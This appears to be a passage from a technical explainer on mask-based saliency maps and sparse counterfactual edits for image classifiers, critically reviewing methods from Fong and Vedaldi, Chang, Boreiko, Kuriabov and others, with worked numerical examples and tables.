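Fong and Vedaldi did not measure how much each remedy contributed. The shapes in the sky appeared when they used a constant colour with the same λ₁, λ₂ and β that they normally use with blur, so the two penalties at those weights were not enough on their own to prevent the shapes.

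They checked whether the finished masks depended on fine detail by blurring them further, converting them to on/off regions, and applying them to 5,000 images with all three replacements. The scores fell quickly with each replacement, even though the search had used only one. This is good evidence that the masks cover regions that matter and don't just exploit one kind of replacement.

However, a penalty that suits large objects can hide the classifier's reliance on small ones. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that the method failed on very small objects, and attributed this to the L1 and total variation terms. In a test on about 20,000 photographs, the strongest point of the mask landed on the right object 37% of the time, compared with 28% for always guessing the centre of the image and 45% for sliding a grey patch over the image to find where the classifier's score drops most.

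### How λ chooses the area

Suppose that the search could find three masks for one photograph. They cover 5%, 10% and 30% of the image, and removing those regions leaves scores of 0.30, 0.08 and 0.01. The table gives the score plus λ times the area, with the lowest total in each column in bold:

| Area removed | Score left | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.30 | 0.305 | 0.35 | **0.80** |
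| 10% | 0.08 | 0.09 | **0.18** | 1.08 |
| 30% | 0.01 | **0.04** | 0.31 | 3.01 |

With the same classifier, photograph and three masks, the explanation covers between 5% and 30% of the picture, depending on λ. Enlarging the mask from 5% to 10% lowers the score by 0.22 for an extra 0.05 of area, which is worthwhile only if λ is below 4.4. Enlarging it from 10% to 30% lowers the score by another 0.07 for an extra 0.20 of area, which is worthwhile only if λ is below 0.35. If the original score was 0.90, the best choice at any λ above 12 is to remove nothing.

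Some masks don't have the lowest total at any λ. Suppose a 20% mask is also available and leaves a score of 0.06. At λ = 0.35, the 10% and 30% masks tie at 0.115, and the 20% mask comes to 0.13. Of the three, the 30% mask has the lowest total when λ is smaller and the 10% mask has the lowest when λ is larger, so the penalty never selects the 20% mask. A search with the area fixed at 20% would find it. A penalty and a fixed limit are therefore not always equivalent, although they were in the simple cases of the previous section.

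The effect of a given λ also depends on the formula it appears in. Fong and Vedaldi use 10⁻⁴ for each mask value. Summed over their 784 values, this adds 0.08 for removing the whole image. Summed over all 50,176 pixels, it would add 5.0. On the table's scale, a λ of 0.08 selects the 30% mask and a λ of 5.0 selects the 5% mask. Fong and Vedaldi raised λ to 10⁻³ when they compared their masks with human-drawn boxes around objects. Chang and colleagues found that Fong and Vedaldi's search needed a λ about five times as large as their own search did to produce similar-looking maps, and that both searches produced more artefacts when λ was low.

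### Fixing the area

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that a mask's score, area and smoothness have no common unit, so a given trade-off between them has no clear meaning. They instead fix the area at a chosen fraction a of the image and look for the smooth mask of that area that keeps the class score as high as possible when the rest of the image is blurred.

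To hold the mask's area at its target during gradient search, one method sorts the mask values from smallest to largest and compares them with a list that has the right number of zeros followed by the right number of ones. The penalty is the squared distance between the two lists. For a mask with ten values and a target of 20%, the list is eight zeros followed by two ones. A mask with eight zeros and two ones has a penalty of zero wherever the ones are. If all ten values are 0.2, the total is still 2, but the penalty is 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.6. The penalty therefore enforces the area and, unlike a penalty on the total alone, also pushes the values to 0 or 1.

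This penalty also has a weight, but its size matters much less. They want to satisfy the area limit almost exactly, so they make the weight as large as the computation tolerates, starting at 300 and doubling it twice over 1,600 steps. The mask is smooth by construction. Each value on a small grid contributes a soft-edged disc, and each pixel takes the highest value among the discs that reach it. Ordinary smoothing would lower the peaks, so small regions would never reach a value of 1.

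They then repeat the search for areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and report the smallest one at which the preserved region scores at least as high as the whole image. The sweep is more informative than any single mask. For a photograph of a banjo, the 5% mask shows the fret board, and larger masks add the rest of the instrument. In the invented example above, a sweep would report the scores for all three areas, showing that most of the drop comes with the first 10%.

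The method's final area still depends on a chosen threshold, the score that counts as high enough. Fong and colleagues use the score of the untouched image, and a lower threshold would give smaller regions. But their threshold has a plain meaning, "as confident as before", which is the same for every image.

### When a part scores higher than the whole

Fong and colleagues found that preserving about 15% of a photograph of a porcupine gave a higher score than showing the network the whole image. Blurring only the most effective 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything.

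This may be partly because the other 85% contained features that count against "porcupine". They used the raw class score, before the step that turns scores into probabilities adding up to 1, so a higher score for another animal could not by itself have lowered the score for "porcupine". The search may also have found a region whose outline and blurred surroundings happen to raise the score. It picks the best of an enormous number of regions, and some will score well for reasons that have little to do with the animal.

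The smallest area that keeps the score need not contain everything that supported the original decision. It can leave out evidence for the class and still match the score of the full image, as long as it also leaves out enough evidence against the class.

### Would no smaller mask do?

Fong and colleagues make the strong claim that any mask smaller than the one they report would give a score below the threshold, and that one mask therefore describes a family of possible changes.

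If a mask covering 20% of the image keeps the score, running the network once proves that 20% is enough. To prove that no smaller mask would work, the search would have to find the best possible mask for every smaller area, and gradient search doesn't guarantee this. It starts from one mask, in this case one that preserves everything, and makes small improvements until it finds no more. Another starting mask might lead to a better result. Checking every mask is impossible, since there are about 10⁶⁶ ways to choose 5% of the cells in a 28 by 28 grid.

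The sweep also skips most areas. If the 10% mask fails and the 20% mask succeeds, the smallest sufficient area could be 11%, even if every search was perfect. The claim also covers only masks smooth enough to be included in the search. A scattering of single pixels, like the one in the sky above the pole, might keep the score with a much smaller area. Excluding such masks is sensible, but it limits the claim to smooth regions filled with blur.

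Fong and colleagues checked whether larger areas gave higher scores, and found that this held among the areas below the reported one for 98.45% of ImageNet's validation images. This suggests the search behaves consistently, but a search could miss the best mask at every area and still produce rising scores. The check is also easy to pass when the reported area is small. If the reported area is 10%, only the 5% mask lies below it, so there is no pair to compare.

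The reported area is therefore best read as an upper limit on how much of the image the network needs. Running the search from several starting points would tighten this limit, and even one success with a smaller mask would show that the network doesn't need the full reported area for that image.

### What fills the gap

Chang and colleagues tested the effect of the fill by changing only that part of the method. Their search gives each pixel a probability of staying in the image. At each step it draws a batch of random on/off masks from these probabilities, fills in the removed pixels, runs the classifier, and adjusts the probabilities. They compared three simple fills with three that depend on the surrounding pixels, the most advanced of which was a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained to fill in missing parts of photographs.

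Two metrics scored the masks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with lower numbers better for both. The saliency metric is computed by cropping each image to the tightest box around the marked pixels, enlarging the crop to full size, and running the classifier on it. The score is the logarithm of the box's share of the image (counted as at least 5%) minus the logarithm of the classifier's probability for the class. Localisation error is the share of images in which the box fails to match a human-drawn box around the object.

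| Fill | Saliency metric | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Random colours | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Average of nearby pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| GAN | −0.021 | 57.0% |

Replacing blur with the GAN improves the saliency metric by 0.79. If the classifier were equally confident with both, that would mean a box less than half the size. But the GAN does worst on localisation, because its masks often mark only part of an object, such as a bird's head, while the human boxes contain the whole bird. The best fill therefore depends on whether the mask is supposed to show the object or enough evidence to recognise it.

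On a smaller set of 1,000 images, they separated the effect of the fill from that of the search. With blur as the fill, switching from Fong and Vedaldi's search to their own improved the saliency metric from 1.097 to 0.763. Replacing the blur with the GAN then improved it to −0.092, a larger gain than the one from changing the search.

It also affects how much regularisation the mask needs. With the average colour as the fill, Chang and colleagues needed a coarser mask to avoid artefacts than they did with the GAN. More total variation removed further artefacts with either fill, but too much of it erased parts of the mask that mattered. They saw more artefacts in deletion than in preservation and suggest a reason for it. To lower the probability of one ImageNet class, a pattern only has to resemble any of the other 999, whereas keeping the probability high requires evidence for that particular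 class. (The size penalties in their two printed objectives appear to have been swapped, since the one for deletion rewards removing more of the image.)

A drawback of a realistic fill is that the generative model can put evidence back. If the search hides a bird's beak and the GAN paints in another, the score doesn't drop, and the beak looks unimportant in the deletion task. Likewise, a small preserved region may be enough only because the GAN can reconstruct the rest of the scene from it. The mask then reflects what the GAN can predict as well as what the classifier uses. Chang and colleagues accept that their method can only be as good as the generative model.

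This kind of fill has a principled justification and a practical one. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) analyse 26 methods that explain a model by removing features, including Fong and Vedaldi's. They argue that averaging over plausible values given the rest of the input, which Chang and colleagues approximate, is the only kind of removal consistent with the standard axioms of probability. The practical reason, which Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, is that when the altered image looks like nothing in the training data, one can't tell whether the location of the change or its nature caused a drop in the score.

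Blur is still a legitimate way to test how the classifier would respond if part of the picture were out of focus, but it does not test what would happen if that part had contained something else. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of related methods that give each feature a score, concludes that every such method relies on assumptions and that papers should report the reference they used. Papers that use masks should likewise report the fill next to the map.

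### Training a network to predict the mask

Searching for a mask takes hundreds of steps per image, or about a minute with Chang and colleagues' method. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, instead trained a second network, a masker, that produces a mask in a single pass. They trained one masker for each of three classifiers, each on 250,000 ImageNet photographs. The training objective rewards masks that keep the class score high inside the region and low outside it, and penalises area and roughness.

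The penalties now act during training, so one choice of weights affects every mask the network produces. Without them, the easiest solution is to preserve the whole image. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) uses an L1 penalty to prevent this and a total variation penalty to keep the masks smooth. Its masker also receives the classifier's internal activations from five depths, so it doesn't have to infer from the pixels alone what the classifier detected.

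Different objects need masks of different areas, so a single fixed area does not suit a masker. *What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder et al., 2022) adapts the sorting method to allow a range of areas. With limits of 5% and 30%, for example, the highest 5% of mask values should be 1, everything below the highest 30% should be 0, and the values in between are free. The method also adds the average mask value to the loss to favour smaller regions within the range.

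Because a masker has to work on many images, it should be less able to exploit the quirks of a single one, but it can also learn what objects look like. Dabkowski and Gal describe their masks for two of the classifiers as precise enough to outline objects. But a classifier that recognises a dog by its face doesn't need the dog's outline, so the outline may have come from the masker. Stalder and colleagues train their masker on the correct labels instead of the classifier's predictions. They justify this by noting that their classifiers made few mistakes on the training images, and suggest using the predictions when mistakes are common. Otherwise, the masker would learn to find the labelled object even when the classifier relied on something else.

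Some differences between masks do seem to come from the classifier. Dabkowski and Gal found slightly larger masks for AlexNet, the oldest and weakest of their three classifiers, and suggest that a weaker classifier needs more evidence. The maskers were trained separately, which could also explain the difference. But Chang and colleagues, who used no masker, saw a similar difference in their examples. AlexNet's masks for a bird covered more of the body, while those of two newer networks concentrated on the head.

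### Contours and very small masks

Two methods from 2025 make masks compact in different ways. The first, *Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025), goes back to searching on each image, but restricts the mask to the inside of one smooth closed curve. A centre, a basic radius and a few waves that push the curve in and out define its shape. With five waves, the curve takes only 13 numbers to describe, compared with 784 for Fong and Vedaldi's grid. A curve this simple can't form scattered patterns, so the artefacts disappear without a total variation penalty. A separate penalty on the higher-frequency waves keeps the curve round.

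The method keeps the area penalty but adjusts its weight during the search. It compares the network's internal representation of the full image with that of the preserved part. The weight is 1 when their similarity is 0, 2 when it is 0.5, and 5 when it is 0.8 or higher, so the search looks for the right region first and then shrinks it. Because the comparison uses the internal representation instead of the score for one class, the curve shows what that representation depends on, which may include things irrelevant to the decision.

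The next table compares the contours with the 2019 method of Fong and colleagues on 100 photographs from each of two collections, ImageNet and COCO. ResNet-50 is a standard classifier, and DINO is a network trained without labels. The numbers are the share of each mask that lies inside the human-marked object:

| Network and photographs | Fixed-area mask | Contour |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.806 | 0.779 |
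| ResNet-50, COCO | 0.514 | 0.602 |
| DINO, ImageNet | 0.758 | 0.814 |
| DINO, COCO | 0.538 | 0.652 |

The 95% confidence intervals overlap in every row. A high share is also weak evidence about the network, because most photographed objects are compact, which favours a method that can only draw compact shapes. The faithfulness measure checks whether the marked regions affect the network's output. For DINO on ImageNet, the paper reports a score of 0.045 for the contours in its main results and describes this as a strength, but its appendix reports −0.033 for the same test, with an interval from −0.118 to 0.051. Neither figure shows that the contours are more faithful than chance.

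The search is stable. In the example Karimzadeh and colleagues show, contours started from nine different places all ended up around the same object. But a single curve cannot leave a hole in the middle or follow a long thin object, and it includes any unimportant pixels it encloses. The search is also slower, taking 8.6 seconds per image compared with 6.1 for the 2019 method.

In *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) train a masker for ResNet-18 to keep as small a region of the image as possible. They set everything outside the mask to black. The remaining pixels have to produce the same label and similar activations at five depths of the network, and the label should also stay the same when random backgrounds replace the black. One penalty limits the mask's area and another limits its total variation. A third adds |m − m²| for each mask value m,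 which is zero at 0 and 1 and largest at 0.5, so the mask has clear edges.

For a photograph of a dog, the mask keeps about 5% of the pixels, and the network is more confident than it was with the full picture. This resembles the porcupine result, although the method and network are different. For an otter, about 2% of the pixels, mostly on the face and fur, are enough to keep the label with high confidence. That would be about 1,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

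Suhail and colleagues also varied the penalty weights. With heavy penalties on area and total variation, the mask kept only a small distinctive part. Lighter penalties added more of a dog and some of the background, and still lighter ones included the whole dog. One mask includes a dog's leash, which they interpret as a shortcut the network learned because dogs in the training data often wear one. That may be right, but a single mask isn't enough to show it, because whether a leash or a patch of background appears depends partly on the weights. They present only examples, with no benchmark or curve of confidence against area, so a reader can't tell whether the otter's 2% is the smallest area at which the network still recognises it or only the size at which the chosen weights stopped the mask from shrinking.

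## What do different penalties do to real images?

The cougar photograph comes from a larger 2022 comparison by Boreiko and colleagues, who made L1, L1.5 and L2 edits of the same ImageNet photographs, using the same network and target classes. They used the budgets given earlier (400 for L1, 50 for L1.5 and 12 for L2). They chose a robust ResNet-50 because edits for ordinary networks show little that a person can recognise. Its developers had trained it against small worst-case changes measured in L2, and Boreiko and colleagues briefly trained it against L1 and L∞ changes as well. It labels 57.5% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, compared with 76.0% for a standard ResNet-50, so the results describe a weaker classifier than most people would choose.

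### One beetle, three edits

One of the photographs shows a dung beetle that the network labelled "tiger beetle" with a probability of 0.85. Boreiko and colleagues searched for edits that would produce the correct label. The L1 edit raised the probability of "dung beetle" to 0.88 by changing isolated pixels, some of them to extreme colours that no beetle has. The L1.5 edit reached 0.99, with most of its changes on the beetle. The L2 edit reached 1.00 and also altered the background.

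All three edits are valid, but each gives a different impression of what was wrong with the original. The same pattern appeared in CIFAR-10's tiny images, where a different robust network had mistaken a cat for a truck, so the pattern does not depend on high resolution.

The next table gives the results for the ImageNet network over many images:

| Measure | L1 | L1.5 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID, standard photographs | 9.6 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
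| FID, unusual photographs | 35.7 | 22.6 | 23.1 |
| FID, average of the two | 22.6 | 14.8 | 15.5 |
| Overlap with the object | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Judged realistic | 37.6% | 49.4% | 43.8% |
| Judged meaningful | 62.0% | 72.5% | 73.6% |
| Judged subtle | 46.5% | 65.8% | 55.6% |

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far a set of images differs statistically from real ones, and lower is better. On standard photographs, a method that changed nothing would get the best score, so Boreiko and colleagues also edited photographs from two collections that differ from ImageNet's usual images. These photographs need substantial changes before they resemble the target class, and L1 does much worse on them.

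### What people thought of the edits

In the user study, 18 participants looked at edits of 94 images. For each image, they marked which of the three edits, if any, were realistic, which introduced meaningful features of the target class, and which made changes that were "subtle, yet understandable".

L1.5 had its largest lead over L2, about ten points, on subtlety. L2 led by one point on meaningfulness, a difference Boreiko and colleagues treat as small. Spreading an edit over the background therefore made it more conspicuous and somewhat less realistic, but people could still recognise the target class in it. People judged even the L1.5 edits realistic slightly less than half the time.

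The participants approved of some edits much more than others. The best-rated edits included turning a promontory into a volcano and a hummingbird into a brambling, while turning a paddle into a bearskin hat was among the worst. In the poorly rated cases, the L1 edits were small spots of intense colour and the L2 edits covered the whole picture.

### How much of the change is on the object?

The overlap figures come from 2,048 photographs in which people had outlined a single object. Boreiko and colleagues took the most heavily changed pixels that together made up 95% of an edit. They then divided the number of those pixels inside the object by the number of pixels in either the edit or the object. A score of 1 means the edit and the object cover the same pixels.

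L1's score of 0.05 on this measure mostly reflects how few pixels its edits change. Suppose the object covers a fifth of a 224 by 224 picture, or about 10,000 pixels. A budget of 400 can push between about 400 and 800 colour values to their limits, so the overlap would be at most 0.08 even if every value were in a different pixel on the object. Boreiko and colleagues describe the L1 changes as well located.

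The measure also inflates L2's score, because an edit that covers the whole picture gets an overlap equal to the object's share of it, which is often large in ImageNet. A score of 0.35 is therefore weak evidence that an edit follows the object.

Two other measures take the size of the changes into account and separate L1.5 from L2 more clearly. With L1.5, 57% of the total change was inside the object, compared with 45% with L2. The average distance between a change and the object was 14.4 pixels for L1.5 and 21.2 for L2, counting changes inside the object as zero. This supports the claim that L1.5 edits are more concentrated on the object, but 43% of the change is still outside it. The difference between the norms is also much smaller than in the earlier invented photograph, where the background's share fell from 83% to 33%.

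Boreiko and colleagues point out that some change outside the outline is legitimate, because an animal may need a different shape to become another species. A change in the background may be what a developer needs to see. When Boreiko and colleagues looked for features that the network had wrongly learned, such as watermark text that it associated with apples, L2 edits exposed them too, while L1 edits showed mostly artefacts.

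### Could the budgets explain the result?

An edit could look dense simply because its budget was large. Boreiko and colleagues chose budgets that usually made the network confident in the target class and the changes visible. They also checked that the L1.5 and L2 edits were similar in size. The L1.5 edits had an average L2 length of 11.0 and the L2 edits were limited to 12, so the L2 edits were at most 9% longer on average. This difference is unlikely to explain why the L2 edits spread over the background much more than the L1.5 edits.

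The L1 edits were probably large enough as well. Moving 400 values from 0 to 1 gives an L2 length of 20, and moving 800 values halfway gives about 14. The edits look strange because the change is concentrated in so few values.

Instead of matching the L2 length, a fair comparison could also give each norm just enough budget to reach the same probability, since the beetle edits ended at 0.88, 0.99 and 1.00. Boreiko and colleagues show edits of one photograph towards "geyser" at several budgets for each norm. The L2 edits either contained no recognisable geyser or had moved far from the original, and the L1 edits had colour artefacts. These results agree with their conclusion but come from a single image.

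The budget also affects which target classes an edit can reach. In one case, the network failed to recognise a coral reef, and its best guess was "Gila monster", with a probability of only 0.12. The table gives the probability of two new target classes as the L1.5 budget increases:

| L1.5 budget | Target "valley" | Target "volcano" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 75 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

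Even an L1.5 budget of 100 failed to turn a black and white football into a tennis ball. The network's confidence stayed below 80%, whereas valid edits typically reached 97% or more. A white pixel turns yellow only if its blue value falls from 1 to 0, and a black pixel only if its red and green values rise from 0 to 1. The budget allows 1,000 of these full changes to colour values, but a ball that filled a quarter of the picture would have about 12,500 pixels. A limit on pixel change thus makes it easy to add stripes to a cat but very hard to recolour a large object, even when the recolouring is simple to describe.

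### Does the best norm depend on the classifier?

The FID advantage of L1.5 over L2 is small, and it reverses on the version of the ImageNet network that had not received the extra training:

| ImageNet network | L1 | L1.5 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust to L2 changes | 27.6 | 16.4 | 15.6 |
| With extra training on other norms | 22.6 | 14.8 | 15.5 |

The extra training improved L1.5 by 1.6 points and L2 by only 0.1. This may be because a search in a given norm exploits the network's weaknesses in that norm, and the original training had dealt mainly with L2. After the extra training, the share of test images on which the network withstood L1.5 attacks rose from 37.4% to 40.1%, which fits this explanation.

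On CIFAR-10, L1.5 had the best average FID for six of the seven classifiers in the main comparison, including one trained only against L2 changes. The exception was RATIO, also trained against L2 changes, which scored 19.1 with L2 and 19.5 with L1.5. The two scores averaged to give 19.5 are 11.7 and 30.4, but their mean is 21.1, so L2's lead may be larger than printed. For three of the other robust networks, L1.5 led by less than a point. L2 also did better in some further tests with differently trained networks.

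Boreiko and colleagues also warn that FID can mislead. With L1.5, one non-robust network got a good score of 12.2 on standard images because the search reached full confidence after barely changing them. On unusual images its score was 62.7, and its edits showed nothing meaningful.

The evidence against L1 is strong for robust networks. It had the worst average FID on every robust network in these comparisons, and people rated it lowest on all three questions. The reasons to prefer L1.5 to L2 are where its changes fall and its subtlety ratings. Whether its images are more realistic depends on the network. The value 1.5 is a compromise with no special significance, and 1.3 or 1.7 might work as well.

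### Making neighbouring changes cheap

Like the L1 penalty on a mask, an Lp norm on an edit does not depend on where the changed pixels are. Structured sparsity penalties depend on which features change, or which ones change together, as well as how many. In *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026) apply this idea to counterfactuals with a penalty called explainability-aware L0, or XA-L0. They start from a misclassified input and look for a small, coherent change that would correct the classification.

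Their objective adds three terms: a loss that falls to zero once the correct class is ahead, XA-L0 with weight λ₁, and the squared L2 size of the edit with weight λ₂. XA-L0 begins with a soft count. A true count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a pixel changes, which gives a gradient search nothing to follow, so they replace the jump with a smooth curve:

$$\sigma(|\delta_i|) = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-10|\delta_i|}} - 1$$

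On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 counts as 0.05 of a changed pixel, a change of 0.1 as 0.46, and a change of 0.5 as 0.99. Enlarging the change further adds almost nothing, as with L0.

For the digits, XA-L0 then adds up pairs of changed pixels instead of single ones:

$$\sum_{(i,j)} W_{ij}\,\sigma(|\delta_i|)\,\sigma(|\delta_j|), \qquad W_{ij} = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{8}\right)$$

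Here d is the distance between the two pixels. The weight W is 0.12 for pixels side by side, 0.39 for pixels two apart, and 0.96 for pixels five apart. The table shows what this does to a few simple edits in which every changed pixel goes from black to white, counting each pair once:

| Changed pixels | Plain count | XA-L0 |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 1 | 0 |
| Four in a square | 4 | 0.9 |
| Four in a row | 4 | 1.8 |
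| Four far apart | 4 | 6.0 |

A plain count gives the last three the same value. With XA-L0, the penalty for the scattered pixels is more than six times the penalty for the square, so the search will use them only if they improve the classification much more than the square does.

The table also shows that XA-L0 is zero when only one pixel changes, so only the squared L2 term discourages such an edit. The penalty for a thin line is twice that for a square with the same number of pixels, which is odd for images of handwriting. Because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of pixels, the penalty rises steeply as an edit grows, even if the edit is compact. It is about 4,100 for a solid block of 10 by 10 pixels, compared with 4,950 for 100 pixels far apart. Compactness therefore reduces the penalty by only 17% for 100 pixels, compared with 85% for four. The penalty favours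 small clusters, and what counts as small depends on the distance built into W, which Kuriabov and colleagues set at two pixels.

### Making changes near edges cheap

For colour photographs they use a different penalty under the same name. An edge detector first estimates where the outlines in the original picture are. Each pixel then gets its own weight, close to zero on a clear edge and higher deep inside a uniform area, and the penalty is the weighted soft count:

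$$\sum_i W_i^{\text{edge}}\,\sigma(|\delta_i|)$$

This version of the penalty has no terms linking pairs of pixels, so it is no lower when neighbouring pixels change together. Changing fifty isolated pixels on fifty different outlines incurs the same penalty as changing a continuous line of fifty pixels, if the edges are equally clear. If the changed pixels form connected shapes, it is because the edges in the image are connected or because the classifier responds to connected shapes.

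Both versions leave faint changes behind because Kuriabov and colleagues use Adam, the same kind of gradient descent that left residue in earlier examples. They remove these afterwards by resetting every change below a threshold. For photographs, they try thresholds from 1 to 10 on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale and keep the largest one that still gives the correct label. They reason that people can't usually see a change of fewer than 10 levels.

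### Results on digits and flowers

Kuriabov and colleagues tested the effect of the penalty weight on five MNIST digits that a small convolutional network had misread. With λ₂ at 0.1 and the threshold at 1 brightness level, they raised λ₁ from 0.0001 to 0.0005 and then to 0.001, and fewer pixels changed each time. They then held λ₁ at 0.0005 and raised the threshold from 1 to 10 and then 15 levels, which removed isolated specks and left the main connected changes. Some of the tidiness of the final edits therefore comes from the threshold rather than the penalty.

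In these pictures, the XA-L0 edits lie on or near the strokes of the digit. Edits made with a plain L0 penalty, or with the elastic-net method of Dhurandhar and colleagues, look more scattered or more extensive. The evidence is only five images, with no measure of how connected the edits are.

The Flowers-102 test is larger but does not vary the weight. It uses 50 photographs that a ResNet-18 had misclassified, and compares XA-L0, the edge version, with the elastic-net method and with SEDC, which replaces whole segments of the picture. XA-L0 changed considerably fewer pixels than either. Its edits were smaller than SEDC's in L2 and similar to the elastic net's. They were also closer to edges than those of the other two methods, but this was almost guaranteed because only XA-L0 penalised distance from an edge.

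A direct comparison with a plain count comes from tests in which Kuriabov and colleagues treat each feature as a column in a table. One dataset consists of handwritten digits reduced to 8 by 8 pixels. Here W depends on how strongly two features are correlated in the training data, instead of on distance. The table gives the average number of features changed:

| Data | Features | XA-L0 | Plain L0 | Squared L2 only |
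|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 8 by 8 | 64 | 2.7 | 29.8 | 55.3 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 7.5 | 21.7 | 28.2 |
| Insurance customers | 85 | 13.8 | 30.0 | 80.7 |

The plain L0 results are suspiciously high, because minimising a count should by definition give the lowest count of any method that corrects the same inputs. If changing about three pixels is enough to correct a digit, a search that changes 30 has not found the sparsest edit, or its penalty weight was too low. The averages also come from each method's runs with a middling L2 distance, so the inputs and distances may differ between methods. The table is better evidence that XA-L0 is easier to optimise than it is evidence that structure makes explanations shorter. A stronger test would use a search that handles counts well, such as the proximal method of Sadiku and colleagues.

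Kuriabov and colleagues also report that XA-L0 edits are more coherent, but their coherence score uses the same weights W as the penalty. The score can match the everyday meaning of coherence only loosely, as one of their examples shows. For a customer the classifier predicted would not buy insurance, XA-L0 changed three of 85 features: relationship status, a brand-related insurance variable and the contribution to a trailer policy. The method had sorted the features into nine groups of related features, and these three came from different groups. The rival edit changed eight features from five groups, so the XA-L0 edit changed fewer features, but they were no more closely related.

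### The assumptions in the penalty

XA-L0 counts changes and adds a human preference about where they are or how they are related. The distance version assumes that a meaningful change is a small patch. The edge version assumes that it follows an outline, on the grounds that people notice edges and that changing them is more likely to alter an object's shape. These assumptions are reasonable if the aim is to make an edit easy to read.

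Penalties that weigh changes more heavily away from edges can give a distorted picture of what the classifier uses. Suppose a network tells two flowers apart by the colour of their petals. Recolouring the inside of a petal is heavily penalised, so the search may instead find a change to the outline that also flips the decision. The explanation would then make it look as if the network relies on shape. To check for this, one could repeat the search with equal weights for all pixels and see whether the changes stay near the edges.

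A small edit can also be meaningless. Kuriabov and colleagues took 100 MNIST digits and tried to turn each into every other digit while keeping XA-L0 plus the squared L2 size below a limit. On their convolutional network, the search succeeded for about 31% of the possible changes with a limit of 120, 82% with a limit of 350, and practically all with a limit of 700. A limit of 700 is roughly enough to repaint a solid 6-by-7 block in a 784-pixel image, or to change more pixels faintly. That seems too little to redraw every digit as every other one, so many of these edits probably change the network's prediction without making the image look like the new digit to a person.

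## Why can a small change flip the decision without explaining it?

An edited image is an adversarial example if the edit changes the network's classification of a digit but not a person's. A targeted attack searches for such an image by minimising the classification loss for a chosen wrong class plus a weighted distance from the original image. These are the same two terms as in the counterfactual objective, so an attacker and someone seeking an explanation would get the same image if they used the same classifier, distance and weight.

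Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how close particular methods come to each other. They assumed a straight-line score with gradient w, and applied the method of Wachter and colleagues with a squared L2 distance. If the score has to rise by m, their formula for the best edit simplifies to:

$$\delta = \frac{m}{\lambda + \|w\|_2^2} \, w$$

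DeepFool, an attack that takes the shortest L2 step across the decision boundary, uses the same expression without λ. Both edits are scaled copies of the gradient, and they coincide as λ approaches zero. With slopes of (4, 2, 1, 1) and a required rise of 11, both give (2, 1, 0.5, 0.5). (The paper gives a nonzero λ for exact equality, but that value doesn't satisfy its own formula.)

Pawelczyk and colleagues then ran both kinds of method on neural networks trained on census data and on records of criminal defendants. They ranked the features by how each edit changed them. The rankings from Wachter and colleagues' method and from two attacks had average correlations of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical rankings. However, every method used an L2 distance and could change every feature. With an L1 distance, the edit in the example would be (2.75, 0, 0, 0), which is very different from DeepFool's.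 The experiment shows that the two fields use nearly the same search, and that their results differ mainly when they use different distances.

### Many small slopes

In a table with a handful of features, an edit that flips the decision is usually large enough to notice. A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 input values, which makes a difference even if each one matters very little. Suppose the slopes of the score have an average size of 0.001. Now change every value by 1/255, one brightness level, in whichever direction raises the score:

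$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \frac{1}{255} \approx 0.59$$

Nobody would see a difference between the two photographs. If the score is the logarithm of the odds of the target class against the original class, a rise of 0.59 multiplies those odds by 1.8. A change of 8 levels, below the 10 levels that Kuriabov and colleagues assume people can see, raises the score by 4.7 and multiplies the odds by about 110. With only four features and the same slopes, a change of 1/255 in each feature would raise the score by 0.000016.

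If the direction of each change were random, most of the effects would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.0015, nearly 400 times less. That is why a classifier can cope well with random noise in a photograph but fail when a search uses the gradient to choose the changes.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2015, but there are others. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) reviews several. One is that adversarial examples lie in improbable regions that the training data doesn't cover. Another is that they lie just outside the real data, near a tilted decision boundary, and that linear behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for them. The arithmetic proves that many weak slopes can add up so that an invisible change flips the decision, but not that every adversarial example arises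 this way.

### Why a sparse penalty doesn't help

A sparse penalty rules out an edit that changes all 150,528 values, but the edit it selects can be just as meaningless. Suppose the search finds 400 values with slopes ten times the average and moves each from 0 to 1. This raises the score by 4 while changing less than 0.3% of the image. The penalty depends only on how many values change and by how much, so a new ear and 400 unrelated specks can receive the same penalty.

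Ordinary networks are very vulnerable to changes of this kind. Boreiko and colleagues tested one that labelled 97.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under an attack with an L1 budget of 12, which can push only a few dozen of an image's 3,072 values to their limits, it got none of the 1,000 test images right. Another network had been trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels in every value, but this gave it little protection against larger changes to a few values, and its accuracy fell from 82.8% to 7.1% under the same attack. These attacks succeeded if the network chose any wrong class, which is easier than making it choose a particular one. But the isolated, oddly coloured pixels in the L1 edits of the dung beetle show that a targeted search can produce the same kind of result even on a robust network.

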